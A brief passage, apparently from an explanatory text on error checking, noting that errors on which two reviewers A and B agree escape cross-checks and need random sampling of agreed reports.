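No number of these checks will find the 17 errors on which A and B agree, so someone has to check a random sample of the agreed reports as well. In this example, a sample of 20 would contain about five errors.
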